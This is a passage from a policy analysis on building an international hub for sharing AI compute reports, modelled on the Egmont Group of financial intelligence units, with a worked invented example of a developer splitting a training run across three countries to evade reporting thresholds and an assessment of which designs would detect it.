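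An FIU needs independence from a minister who wants to use it against his rivals, whereas a compute unit would need independence from a ministry that funds a national AI company and from an intelligence service that wants to read the foreign reports. The unit's own staff are also a risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that even individual employees moving between a regulator and competing firms, or between countries, could have substantial competitive and security consequences. Governments could impose a waiting period before officials join a developer, but anyone who understands these reports can probably earn several times as much by leaving.

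### Limits on use

Egmont's rule that silence can count as consent makes sense when money is about to leave an account. A compute hub would have more time, so it could require explicit consent. The EU's planned default of general consent to pass information on would suit compute even less than Egmont's rule.

Governments would be tempted to misuse the information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that a regulator who gathered compute reports would gain great insight into the state of frontier AI, which would bring commercial and security opportunities. A foreign government could therefore do damage just by reading a report, even if the report never leaked. Units could reduce this risk by answering each other's questions without sharing the reports. Country B's unit might ask whether a named developer had used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at country A's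 providers since January, and country A's unit would reply yes or no. The dates, the number of chips and the name of the provider would stay in country A.

Military projects are harder to cover because, as Trager accepted, national security may require exceptions to reporting. FIUs seldom face this problem, since few bank reports concern another country's army. If a government may withhold military runs without saying so, it can withhold any run. A hub could ask each government to declare how many chips it has exempted, with no further detail. If a country exempted 30,000 chips one year and 300,000 the next, the others would have a reason to ask questions. Some governments would refuse to give even that number, and a hub without inspectors couldn't check it.

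### The channel

A compute hub would handle far fewer messages than the Egmont Secure Web, so carrying them would be simple. Getting members to trust the network would be harder. FinCEN helped design Egmont's current system, and Egmont's members seem content with that, but China would probably not send reports about its developers through software from an American agency, and the United States would probably not use Chinese software. The hub's members would have to inspect the code together.

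National computer emergency teams, which respond to cyberattacks, already cooperate through bodies such as FIRST and, in Asia and the Pacific, APCERT. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries, counts both membership in such a body and international agreements that explicitly cover AI towards a country's ability to exchange information on AI risks. Membership is a reasonable sign that a country's officials know whom to call about an incident like the Medicare break-in. It is weaker evidence that the country could handle compute reports, because emergency teams often want to share warnings about software flaws widely, while almost nobody should see a developer's computing bill.

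Each message would need fixed fields, as on FIU.net. Misspelt names would cause little trouble with so few possible customers, but subsidiaries would be much harder to match. A developer could rent chips through a different company in each country, each with its own tax number, and only their shared ownership would link them. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below Egan and Heim's 25% ownership threshold, so the units would also have to check who controls each company, which takes more work and judgement.

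### Reciprocity when few countries have the chips

Egmont members may stop answering an FIU that never answers them. This is fair in finance, because nearly every country has banks, so nearly every FIU eventually holds something another one wants. Cloud computing is much more concentrated. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that most cloud providers were in the United States, so a compute unit in Kenya, for example, might send ten questions a year and never receive one.

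Egmont's definition of reciprocity, which expects similar information from both sides, would exclude most of the world from a compute hub. A country without large data centres could still report who owns a company registered there, what its customs office knows about a shipment of chips, or what damage an AI system has done on its territory. A hub would do better to judge reciprocity by whether a unit responds to the requests it is able to answer.

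Giving the host countries a reason to join is harder. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can already demand data that American cloud companies store abroad, so they need a hub less than others do. Ho and colleagues suggest incentives for joining an international AI regime, including access to AI technology or computing resources. States could also restrict imports of AI from countries without certification, as they bar flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the UN's aviation agency. These incentives work mostly on countries that need access, and much less on those that control it. The United States would be more likely to join to learn about training runs outside its reach, and how much it could learn would depend on which other countries were members.

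### Admitting a rival

Egmont operates without China, but China's absence would be a much bigger problem for a compute hub because so many frontier developers are there. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, a proposal to the G7 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that cohesive international action will be impossible without countries such as China. Ho and colleagues see a trade-off, in that a club of aligned countries can make decisions more easily but may then find it harder to bring in the others.

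A hub could reduce political conflict by judging countries on their laws, not their foreign policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Staffell and Villalobos, with several co-authors, propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, rather than firms or AI projects, against international standards, so a rival country with sound laws could pass. Egmont similarly disciplines FIUs only for their own conduct, which is how Russia's unit could remain a member. But certification wouldn't make an American official willing to tell a Chinese one about OpenAI's chips.

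A hub could therefore set a small duty for every member, such as confirming or denying that a declared run took place and reporting serious incidents, and let pairs of countries that trust each other agree to share more. Members would be tempted to share no more than the minimum, but even that would go beyond the channel planned by the United States and China, which covers only incidents.

Taiwan's membership would be a bigger problem for a compute hub than it is for Egmont. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. A hub that checked reports against production records would benefit from having Taiwan's authorities as members, and Beijing would object. The hub might avoid this by asking the American companies that design the chips for their sales figures, but then China would have to trust American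 records.

### Feedback and work with firms

A compute unit would get so few reports that it could give every firm the feedback that British banks lack. But telling a cloud company that a report had been useful would reveal an inquiry into a customer whose models might compete with the company's own. The unit could safely say whether a report was complete and its reasons clear, and publish the share of suspicions that proved unfounded. It could also tell customers about routine threshold reports, so they could correct mistakes.

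Most units would have little practice, because if a hub received three suspicious cases a year, staff in many countries might never handle one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* gives countries credit for taking part in multinational exercises with AI scenarios. A hub could go further by sending its members invented cases without warning and timing their replies.

The UK's taskforce is a risky model for cloud companies that compete with their own customers. The name searches under America's section 314(a) would fit better. A compute unit could privately ask each provider how much compute a developer had used and add up the answers, without telling any provider what the others said. Antitrust law would matter less because the companies would share nothing with each other. Egan and Heim, who want providers to share information directly, ask the US government to publish guidance on what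 antitrust law permits. Joint meetings would still be useful for discussing methods, such as the ways customers disguise training as inference, as long as nobody named a customer.

### Checking that reports are true

A payment usually leaves records at two banks, which an FIU can compare, but chip use is recorded only by whoever runs the chip. If the same company owns the chips and trains the model, its own report may be the only evidence of how it used them.

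One possible check is to compare a provider's reports with the number of chips it owns. A provider with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours to sell a year (100,000 × 8,760). The 10,000-chip run from the opening section takes 21.6 million, or about 2.5% of that, which a company could easily explain away as idle time and repairs. So this check would catch a provider that hid half its business, but it could miss the single run a government most wanted to know about.

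It also requires knowing how many chips the provider has. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, and even 500,000 would fill 50 clusters of 10,000 chips each. Locating chips is harder. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers 15% of the chips, although it includes only large sites that public sources can confirm.

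Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips of the kind in the example, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks. Tracking new chips from the factory stays feasible for longer, because so few companies can make them. Their analysis considers only technical feasibility, not law or sovereignty, so it probably underestimates how hard enforcement would be.

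They also compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, none of which relies on reports alone:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Register of where chips are | 7 of 8 |
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 |
| Inspections of suspected sites (challenge inspections) | 6 of 8 |
| Reports of compute use | 5 of 8 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 of 8 |
| Identity checks by compute providers | 2 of 8 |
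| Financial intelligence | 2 of 8 |

Identity checks, the starting point of Egan and Heim's comparison with banks, are among the least popular measures. The proposals mostly concern treaties between governments that might cheat, and an identity check by a cloud company does little to stop a government from breaking a treaty.

### Three designs

A hub could copy Egmont, copy the EU's network or collect the reports itself.

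| | Egmont-style network | EU-style network | Central body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the reports | National units | National units | The central body |
| What crosses borders | Answers to requests, voluntary disclosures | Key facts, automatically, and matches | Every report |
| Law it needs | Permission to share | A binding duty to share | A treaty that obliges governments or firms to report |
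| Finds a split run | If somebody asks | If the owners match | If all the reports arrive |

An Egmont-style network is the easiest to start. Two countries with units that receive compute reports could begin by signing an agreement, and others could join later. Each government would keep its companies' confidential information in its own country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a partly similar structure, which would set a compute threshold and have an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of the developers above it.

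A network of this kind works only if some unit has a reason to ask, which a well-split run doesn't provide. But there are few enough large customers for units to ask about all of them. If ten countries each had 20 large customers, and each unit asked the other nine about each of its own customers four times a year, the units would send 10 × 20 × 9 × 4 = 7,200 requests a year, about a third of the number Egmont's members sent in 2024. Egmont's rules don't allow blanket requests like these, but a compute hub's rules could. The drawback is that each unit would tell nine others who its large customers are, which gives away much of the secrecy that made this design attractive.

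In an EU-style network, units would keep their own files, but when a customer passed a set level, the system would automatically send a few facts to the other members and look for the same owner elsewhere. This would not require an analyst to suspect anything or a government to accuse another country's company. The volume of automatic reports, a serious worry for FIUs, would hardly matter.

FIU.net, however, works under shared data-protection law and a common court. The United States, Japan, the UK and China share neither. A compute hub would arguably need much less law than FIU.net does. A treaty could require members only to share a few fields about any customer above the threshold, and let them stop sharing with a country that cheated. That seems workable among allies but doubtful between rivals, because a government would first have to find out that the other side was cheating.

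The matching would also need a safeguard. There are so few plausible customers that an office could enter all of them as its own list and, even with private set intersection, learn in one comparison which ones the other country had on file. The hub could require a cloud provider's digital signature on every name, so that an office could compare only customers that a provider had reported to it.

The third design has the most detailed proposals. The Centre for Future Generations wants the G7 to back an International Compute Governance Consortium with a Global Compute Registry. Owners of large clusters in member states would report each cluster's location, capacity and any change of owner. They would also report whom they let use it, for what kind of work, and how they verified the user's identity. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*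 (2025), would require governments to give a central body a register of their chip clusters within 120 days, announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, even within their own borders, and accept on-site inspections.

In Ho and colleagues' version, an Advanced AI Governance Organization would mainly set standards and help countries apply them. They leave open whether it would also monitor compliance, and they describe several degrees of monitoring. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, which might include registering training runs. The organization could check whether governments adopt and enforce the rules, as FATF does. The most intrusive option would be for it to detect and inspect large data centres, partly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear sites. They warn that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement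 harder to reach.

A central body would hold both halves of a split training run as soon as the reports arrived, with no requests, consents or matching. It could also compare customers' compute use with the chip register and do the technical work for countries without experts.

A hub that collected every country's compute reports would also hold a great many secrets. No body in finance collects every country's suspicious activity reports. Ho and colleagues expect some states to fear that international inspections would expose their secrets to adversaries, and think that security rules could solve only part of this problem. They also note that negotiations over verification were fraught for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention.

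A central body needn't hold everything. Large data centres are visible from orbit, so a register of their location and capacity gives away less than a list of who is training what. The body could keep the hardware register while national units kept the customer reports and answered each other's questions about them. This combination is an inference from the weaknesses of each design, whereas the Centre for Future Generations would put both kinds of information in one registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also pairs national regulation with an international agency, though as two of four institutions in a larger plan. A split system would still fail if a government lied about its own customers, but other governments could use the register to see how much computing the false reports had to account for.

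### Does finance depend on FATF and Egmont?

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a monitoring regime can't survive without international bodies. Criminals can avoid a bank's checks by moving money across borders, through informal transfer networks or into cryptocurrency. The anti-money-laundering regime has still lasted about thirty years and spread to more than 200 jurisdictions. Ansari says it survives this evasion "only because" it has built FATF, FATF's country evaluations, and the Egmont Group. AI monitoring without similar bodies would face the same evasion with no comparable way to respond.

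The argument is plausible, but Ansari offers no figures on how much evasion these bodies prevent. The regime's survival is also weak evidence that it has contained money launderers, because its laws, compliance departments and annual reports would exist whether or not launderers were being stopped.

The evidence on information exchange between FIUs is mixed. Foreign FIUs supplied useful background in the Philippine case, but evaluators found many European FIUs slow to reply and rarely willing to share information without being asked. Neither finding shows how much cross-border money laundering the exchange prevents.

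"Only" is also too strong for Egmont. Reports from American banks rose sharply after a fine in 1985, four years before the G7 created FATF and ten before Egmont began, so a government can make domestic reporting work without either. This doesn't answer Ansari's point about cross-border evasion. China's case is more relevant to that point, because its FIU relies on bilateral agreements outside Egmont. Either those agreements serve some of the same purposes as Egmont, or a large economy can run a reporting regime with poor international exchange of information.

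FATF probably matters more than Egmont, because without FATF's standard and public lists, Egmont would have had far fewer offices to connect. For compute, this suggests that governments need an agreed standard for national units, and some consequence for ignoring it, before a secure network is much use. Nigeria changed its law after Egmont suspended it, which supports the idea that pressure works.

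A researcher could test the claim about Egmont by counting the Nigerian cases that involved foreign information before, during and after the same suspension, and comparing them with the counts for Ghana. One short suspension in one country wouldn't settle much, but a large drop in Nigeria and not in Ghana would be better evidence than anyone has offered so far.

### Where the banking comparison breaks down

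Ansari applies the lesson from finance to inference, where a provider handles a large number of small requests from many users. For the chips that train frontier models, Ansari prefers the comparison with arms control, because a few large facilities produce a few valuable things. Ansari rates identity checks on users as a central tool for a national regulator but only a supporting one for an international agreement. Technical proof, such as hardware-signed records of what a chip ran, works better for international agreements because several countries can agree on one authority to verify it. Egmont does no such verification, so a hub would have to add it.

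The banking comparison seems to apply to training by developers that rent chips from several cloud companies. Monitoring developers that train in their own buildings would have to rely mainly on the arms-control tools of chip registers and inspections.

Compute reports may also concern a government's own projects. When country A's FIU writes to country B's about the furniture importer, it assumes that country B wants to catch him too. That is sometimes false, a problem Egmont's 18 tests of independence address, but it is true often enough for the system to work. Country B's government may, however, be paying for a very large training run, in which case its compute unit would be reporting on its own employer. None of the tools Ansari rates is adequate against a technically strong state that runs its own AI systems. Arms-control treaties deal with this problem by providing for foreign inspectors,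 whom Egmont has never needed.

Incidents would need separate treatment, because one like the Medicare break-in wouldn't appear in any compute report. Ansari's model for incident reporting is aviation, where investigators are independent of both airlines and regulators and a report doesn't by itself create legal liability. A hub might carry both kinds of report on one network, but it would be unwise to apply the same secrecy rules to both, because other airlines need to read a crash report to learn from it, while compute reports are safest when very few people read them.

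Compute reporting could come to resemble bank reporting more closely over time. If developers get more of a model's ability from computing done when the model is used, as Ansari expects, officials would learn less from a few large training runs and would have to look at millions of small transactions. Providers would then need automatic filters and rules about which customers to report. Like banks, they would be tempted to report too many.

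## A worked example of one training run in three countries

This example is invented. An AI developer called Aldermoor wants to train a model with 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days without any government finding out. It rents a third of the chips it needs from a cloud company in each of countries A, B and C. Each country has a national compute unit, and the units exchange information through a hub that copies Egmont's rules. A cloud company must report any customer that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in California's law.

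### The arithmetic

At 35% of its top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, each chip performs 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>. That is a realistic share, since Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 30% for a 100-day run. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip contributes

3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.02 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

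and the run needs

2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3.02 × 10<sup>21</sup> ≈ 79,000 chips,

or about 26,000 at each provider. Each provider sees 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a fifth below the threshold. The whole run is 2.4 times the threshold and passes it on day 42.

Somebody with $24,000 in cash could do the same by depositing $8,000 at each of three American banks, since each deposit is below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare the two practices and call the splitting of AI work "compute structuring". Aldermoor would be somewhat easier to spot than the depositor, because an order for 26,000 chips is much more conspicuous than a deposit of $8,000.

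### Threshold reports only

No provider files a report, and the run ends on day 100. No unit has a reason to ask the others anything, so the hub carries no messages on the case. Adding more countries to the hub wouldn't help, and neither would requiring developers to declare their own runs, because Aldermoor wouldn't declare this one.

### One provider becomes suspicious

Aldermoor told its provider in country A that it would be running a finished model for paying users. By day 20, the provider's engineers have noticed that the chips exchange results in the steady pattern typical of training, and that data regularly leave the cluster for addresses in countries B and C. Seferis and Fist consider such traffic suspicious because a training run doesn't normally need to exchange data with the outside world. The provider files a suspicion report.

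Country A's unit spends ten days on the report and writes to the other two units on day 30. The addresses link the case to both countries, as Egmont's rules would require. Egmont's target is at least an interim answer within 30 business days, or about 42 calendar days, so the answers are due on day 72. By then the run has completed 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and has 28 days left.

An interim answer may contain nothing useful, because neither foreign unit has a report on Aldermoor and each must first ask the cloud company in its own country. If the analyst had written to them after day 58, even the interim answers might have arrived after the run ended.

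She could get an answer sooner by marking the request urgent. Under the Egmont Group's principles, a unit that receives an urgent request should make its best efforts to answer by the requested deadline. If she asks for an answer within ten days and gets one, she learns about the other two shares on day 40, just before the total passes the threshold. Cloud companies already have billing records, so ten days seems feasible.

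All of this depends on the provider looking closely at a valuable customer. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Aldermoor's contract in country A is worth about $127 million.

### Coded matching

With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the matching software has no records to compare, so this version adds a rule that providers send their national unit a short record of any customer that reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, an earlier proposal on export controls, also recommends monitoring use below the threshold, partly to detect structuring.

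Aldermoor uses 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day at each provider and reaches the lower level on day 13. If providers have a week to file, all three records have arrived by day 20 and the software finds the same customer in each. The records also show how many chips Aldermoor has reserved and for how long, so the analysts can work out, with four-fifths of the run still to come, that it will end far above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

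The match would fail if the records named only Aldermoor's local subsidiaries, so providers would have to record the parent company in a standard form. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers could use customer identifiers instead of legal names. That would protect customers' privacy somewhat, but every provider would need to give all of Aldermoor's subsidiaries the same identifier.

A match doesn't prove that the three shares belong to one run, either. Aldermoor might claim that it is training three separate models, and the units would need evidence that the sites exchange data or pass a partly trained model between them.

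### One country outside the hub

Suppose country C has not joined. The records from A and B add up to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is still above the threshold, so the two units have a case even though they underestimate the run by a third. The compute they can see passes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on day 63 instead of day 42.

This result depends on the equal split. If Aldermoor did more than 58% of the work in country C, the other two shares together would stay below the threshold. Aldermoor would need about 46,000 chips there, so the damage from one country's absence depends mainly on how many chips its cloud companies can supply. Satellites should be able to see a cluster of that size, but an image wouldn't show who was renting it. Country A's government could ask country C's directly, though without the hub's rules on deadlines and confidentiality.

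### Choices that changed the outcome

Matching worked more because of the lower reporting level than because of the software. Two other changes would have exposed the run even without a suspicious provider or a match.

One option is to count the computation that the rented chips could have done at top speed. Each provider's 26,000 chips could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, so each provider would have to file a threshold report on day 44. Providers can calculate this from the invoice alone, but it overstates Aldermoor's computation almost threefold.

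The other is a limit on speed, which Seferis and Fist would add to the limit on total computation. They assume that a developer wants a new model within about 18 months, because competitors will overtake a developer that takes much longer. They would therefore set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model under it would take at least three years. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three years requires about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. Each of Aldermoor's shares runs at about nine times that speed, so each provider would flag its share on the first day.

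To stay under the speed limit, Aldermoor would have to divide the run into at least 27 parts, but Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. The limit would also catch any customer that kept about 3,000 of these chips busy. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs and expect few companies to be affected, although they haven't tested their method on real cloud customers.

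| Design | What happens | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on actual use | No report | – |
| Suspicion report, ordinary request | Country A's unit may learn of the other shares | 72 |
| Suspicion report, urgent request | Country A's unit may learn of the other shares | 40 |
| Threshold on use at top speed | Each provider reports its own share | 44 |
| Records from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with matching | All three units find the same customer | 20 |
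| Limit on speed | Each provider flags its own share | 1 |

The units also need to keep records of past customers. Aldermoor could do the three parts one after another, which Seferis and Fist consider the most straightforward way to split a run. If it used all 79,000 chips in A, then in B, then in C, it would leave A on day 33 and B on day 67. An answer on day 72 that covered only current customers would miss the parts done in A and B.

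### A developer with ordinary reasons

Now suppose that Aldermoor has nothing to hide and uses three cloud companies because none of them has 79,000 chips free. Spreading work over several sites is becoming normal. Microsoft explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it linked AI data centres in different states partly because of the availability of land and power, and it names OpenAI among the network's users. Amazon also supplies OpenAI with computing, according to *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues.

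Aldermoor would leave the same records at the three providers whether it was acting lawfully or evading the rules. The units could tell the two cases apart if a lawful Aldermoor had declared the run beforehand, naming its owner and all three providers and stating the total computation. The match would then confirm the declaration.

The table estimates what this would cost, assuming that staff time costs $150 an hour. The hours are guesses.

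| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by three providers | 120 | $18,000 |
| One declaration | 80 | $12,000 |
| Questions from three national units | 180 | $27,000 |
| Total | 380 | $57,000 |

The chips cost about $380 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the paperwork adds less than 0.02%, a minor expense even if the guesses are ten times too low. But if Aldermoor had already rented the chips and had to leave them idle for ten days while the units checked its declaration, it would lose $38 million. Waiting 42 days for interim answers would cost about $160 million. The units should therefore let a declared run start while they check it.

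The value of secrecy is harder to estimate, but a leak to a competitor could easily cost the company more than the paperwork. The evasive Aldermoor avoids both the paperwork and the risk of a leak, so a hub that leaks would give honest developers a reason to evade reporting too.

### Whether a run can be spread this widely

One company can already train a model in several of its own data centres at once, as Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that 93% of the time was spent on useful work, compared with 97% for an earlier, smaller run.

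Training can be split between distant data centres. Epoch AI mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. It also calculates that a run about 200 times the size of Aldermoor's could use 23 American sites on a 4,800 km network, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. But the network would need dedicated fibre-optic cables with very high capacity, and three competing cloud companies in different countries wouldn't build one for a customer without asking what it was for.

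Newer methods need much less communication. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) across four American regions, at connection speeds that existing internet links between data centres could roughly provide. In Google's tests, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. The experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) used thousands of real chips and only simulated larger numbers, so they don't establish that the method would work with Aldermoor's 79,000.

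Independent participants have also trained models together over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way that performs about as well as centrally trained models of similar size. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest such project had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models. The projects were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

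Splitting a run can also waste computation. Epoch AI notes that with an early version of Google's method, going from one group of chips to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. If the split forced Aldermoor to use over 25% more computation, each share would rise from 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to above the threshold, and the simplest design would catch the run. But Google's recent results suggest that the loss can be much smaller, and Aldermoor could add a fourth provider to reduce each share.

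Aldermoor's plan is therefore plausible, but no published experiment has trained a model across unrelated providers at close to that scale. For now, the provider in country A would have a fair chance of noticing the traffic. That chance will probably fall as the sites need to exchange less data. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method could fail if the parts of a run hardly had to communicate. They thought this unlikely at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cited used models of at most a billion parameters. Google and the Covenant project have since trained far larger ones.

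It would be safer for a hub to rely on who owns the customer and how many chips it rents, since neither changes when the traffic shrinks. This would still miss a run spread over thousands of small computers whose owners never rent from a large cloud company. Epoch AI points out that such projects limit what governments can regulate by watching large data centres.
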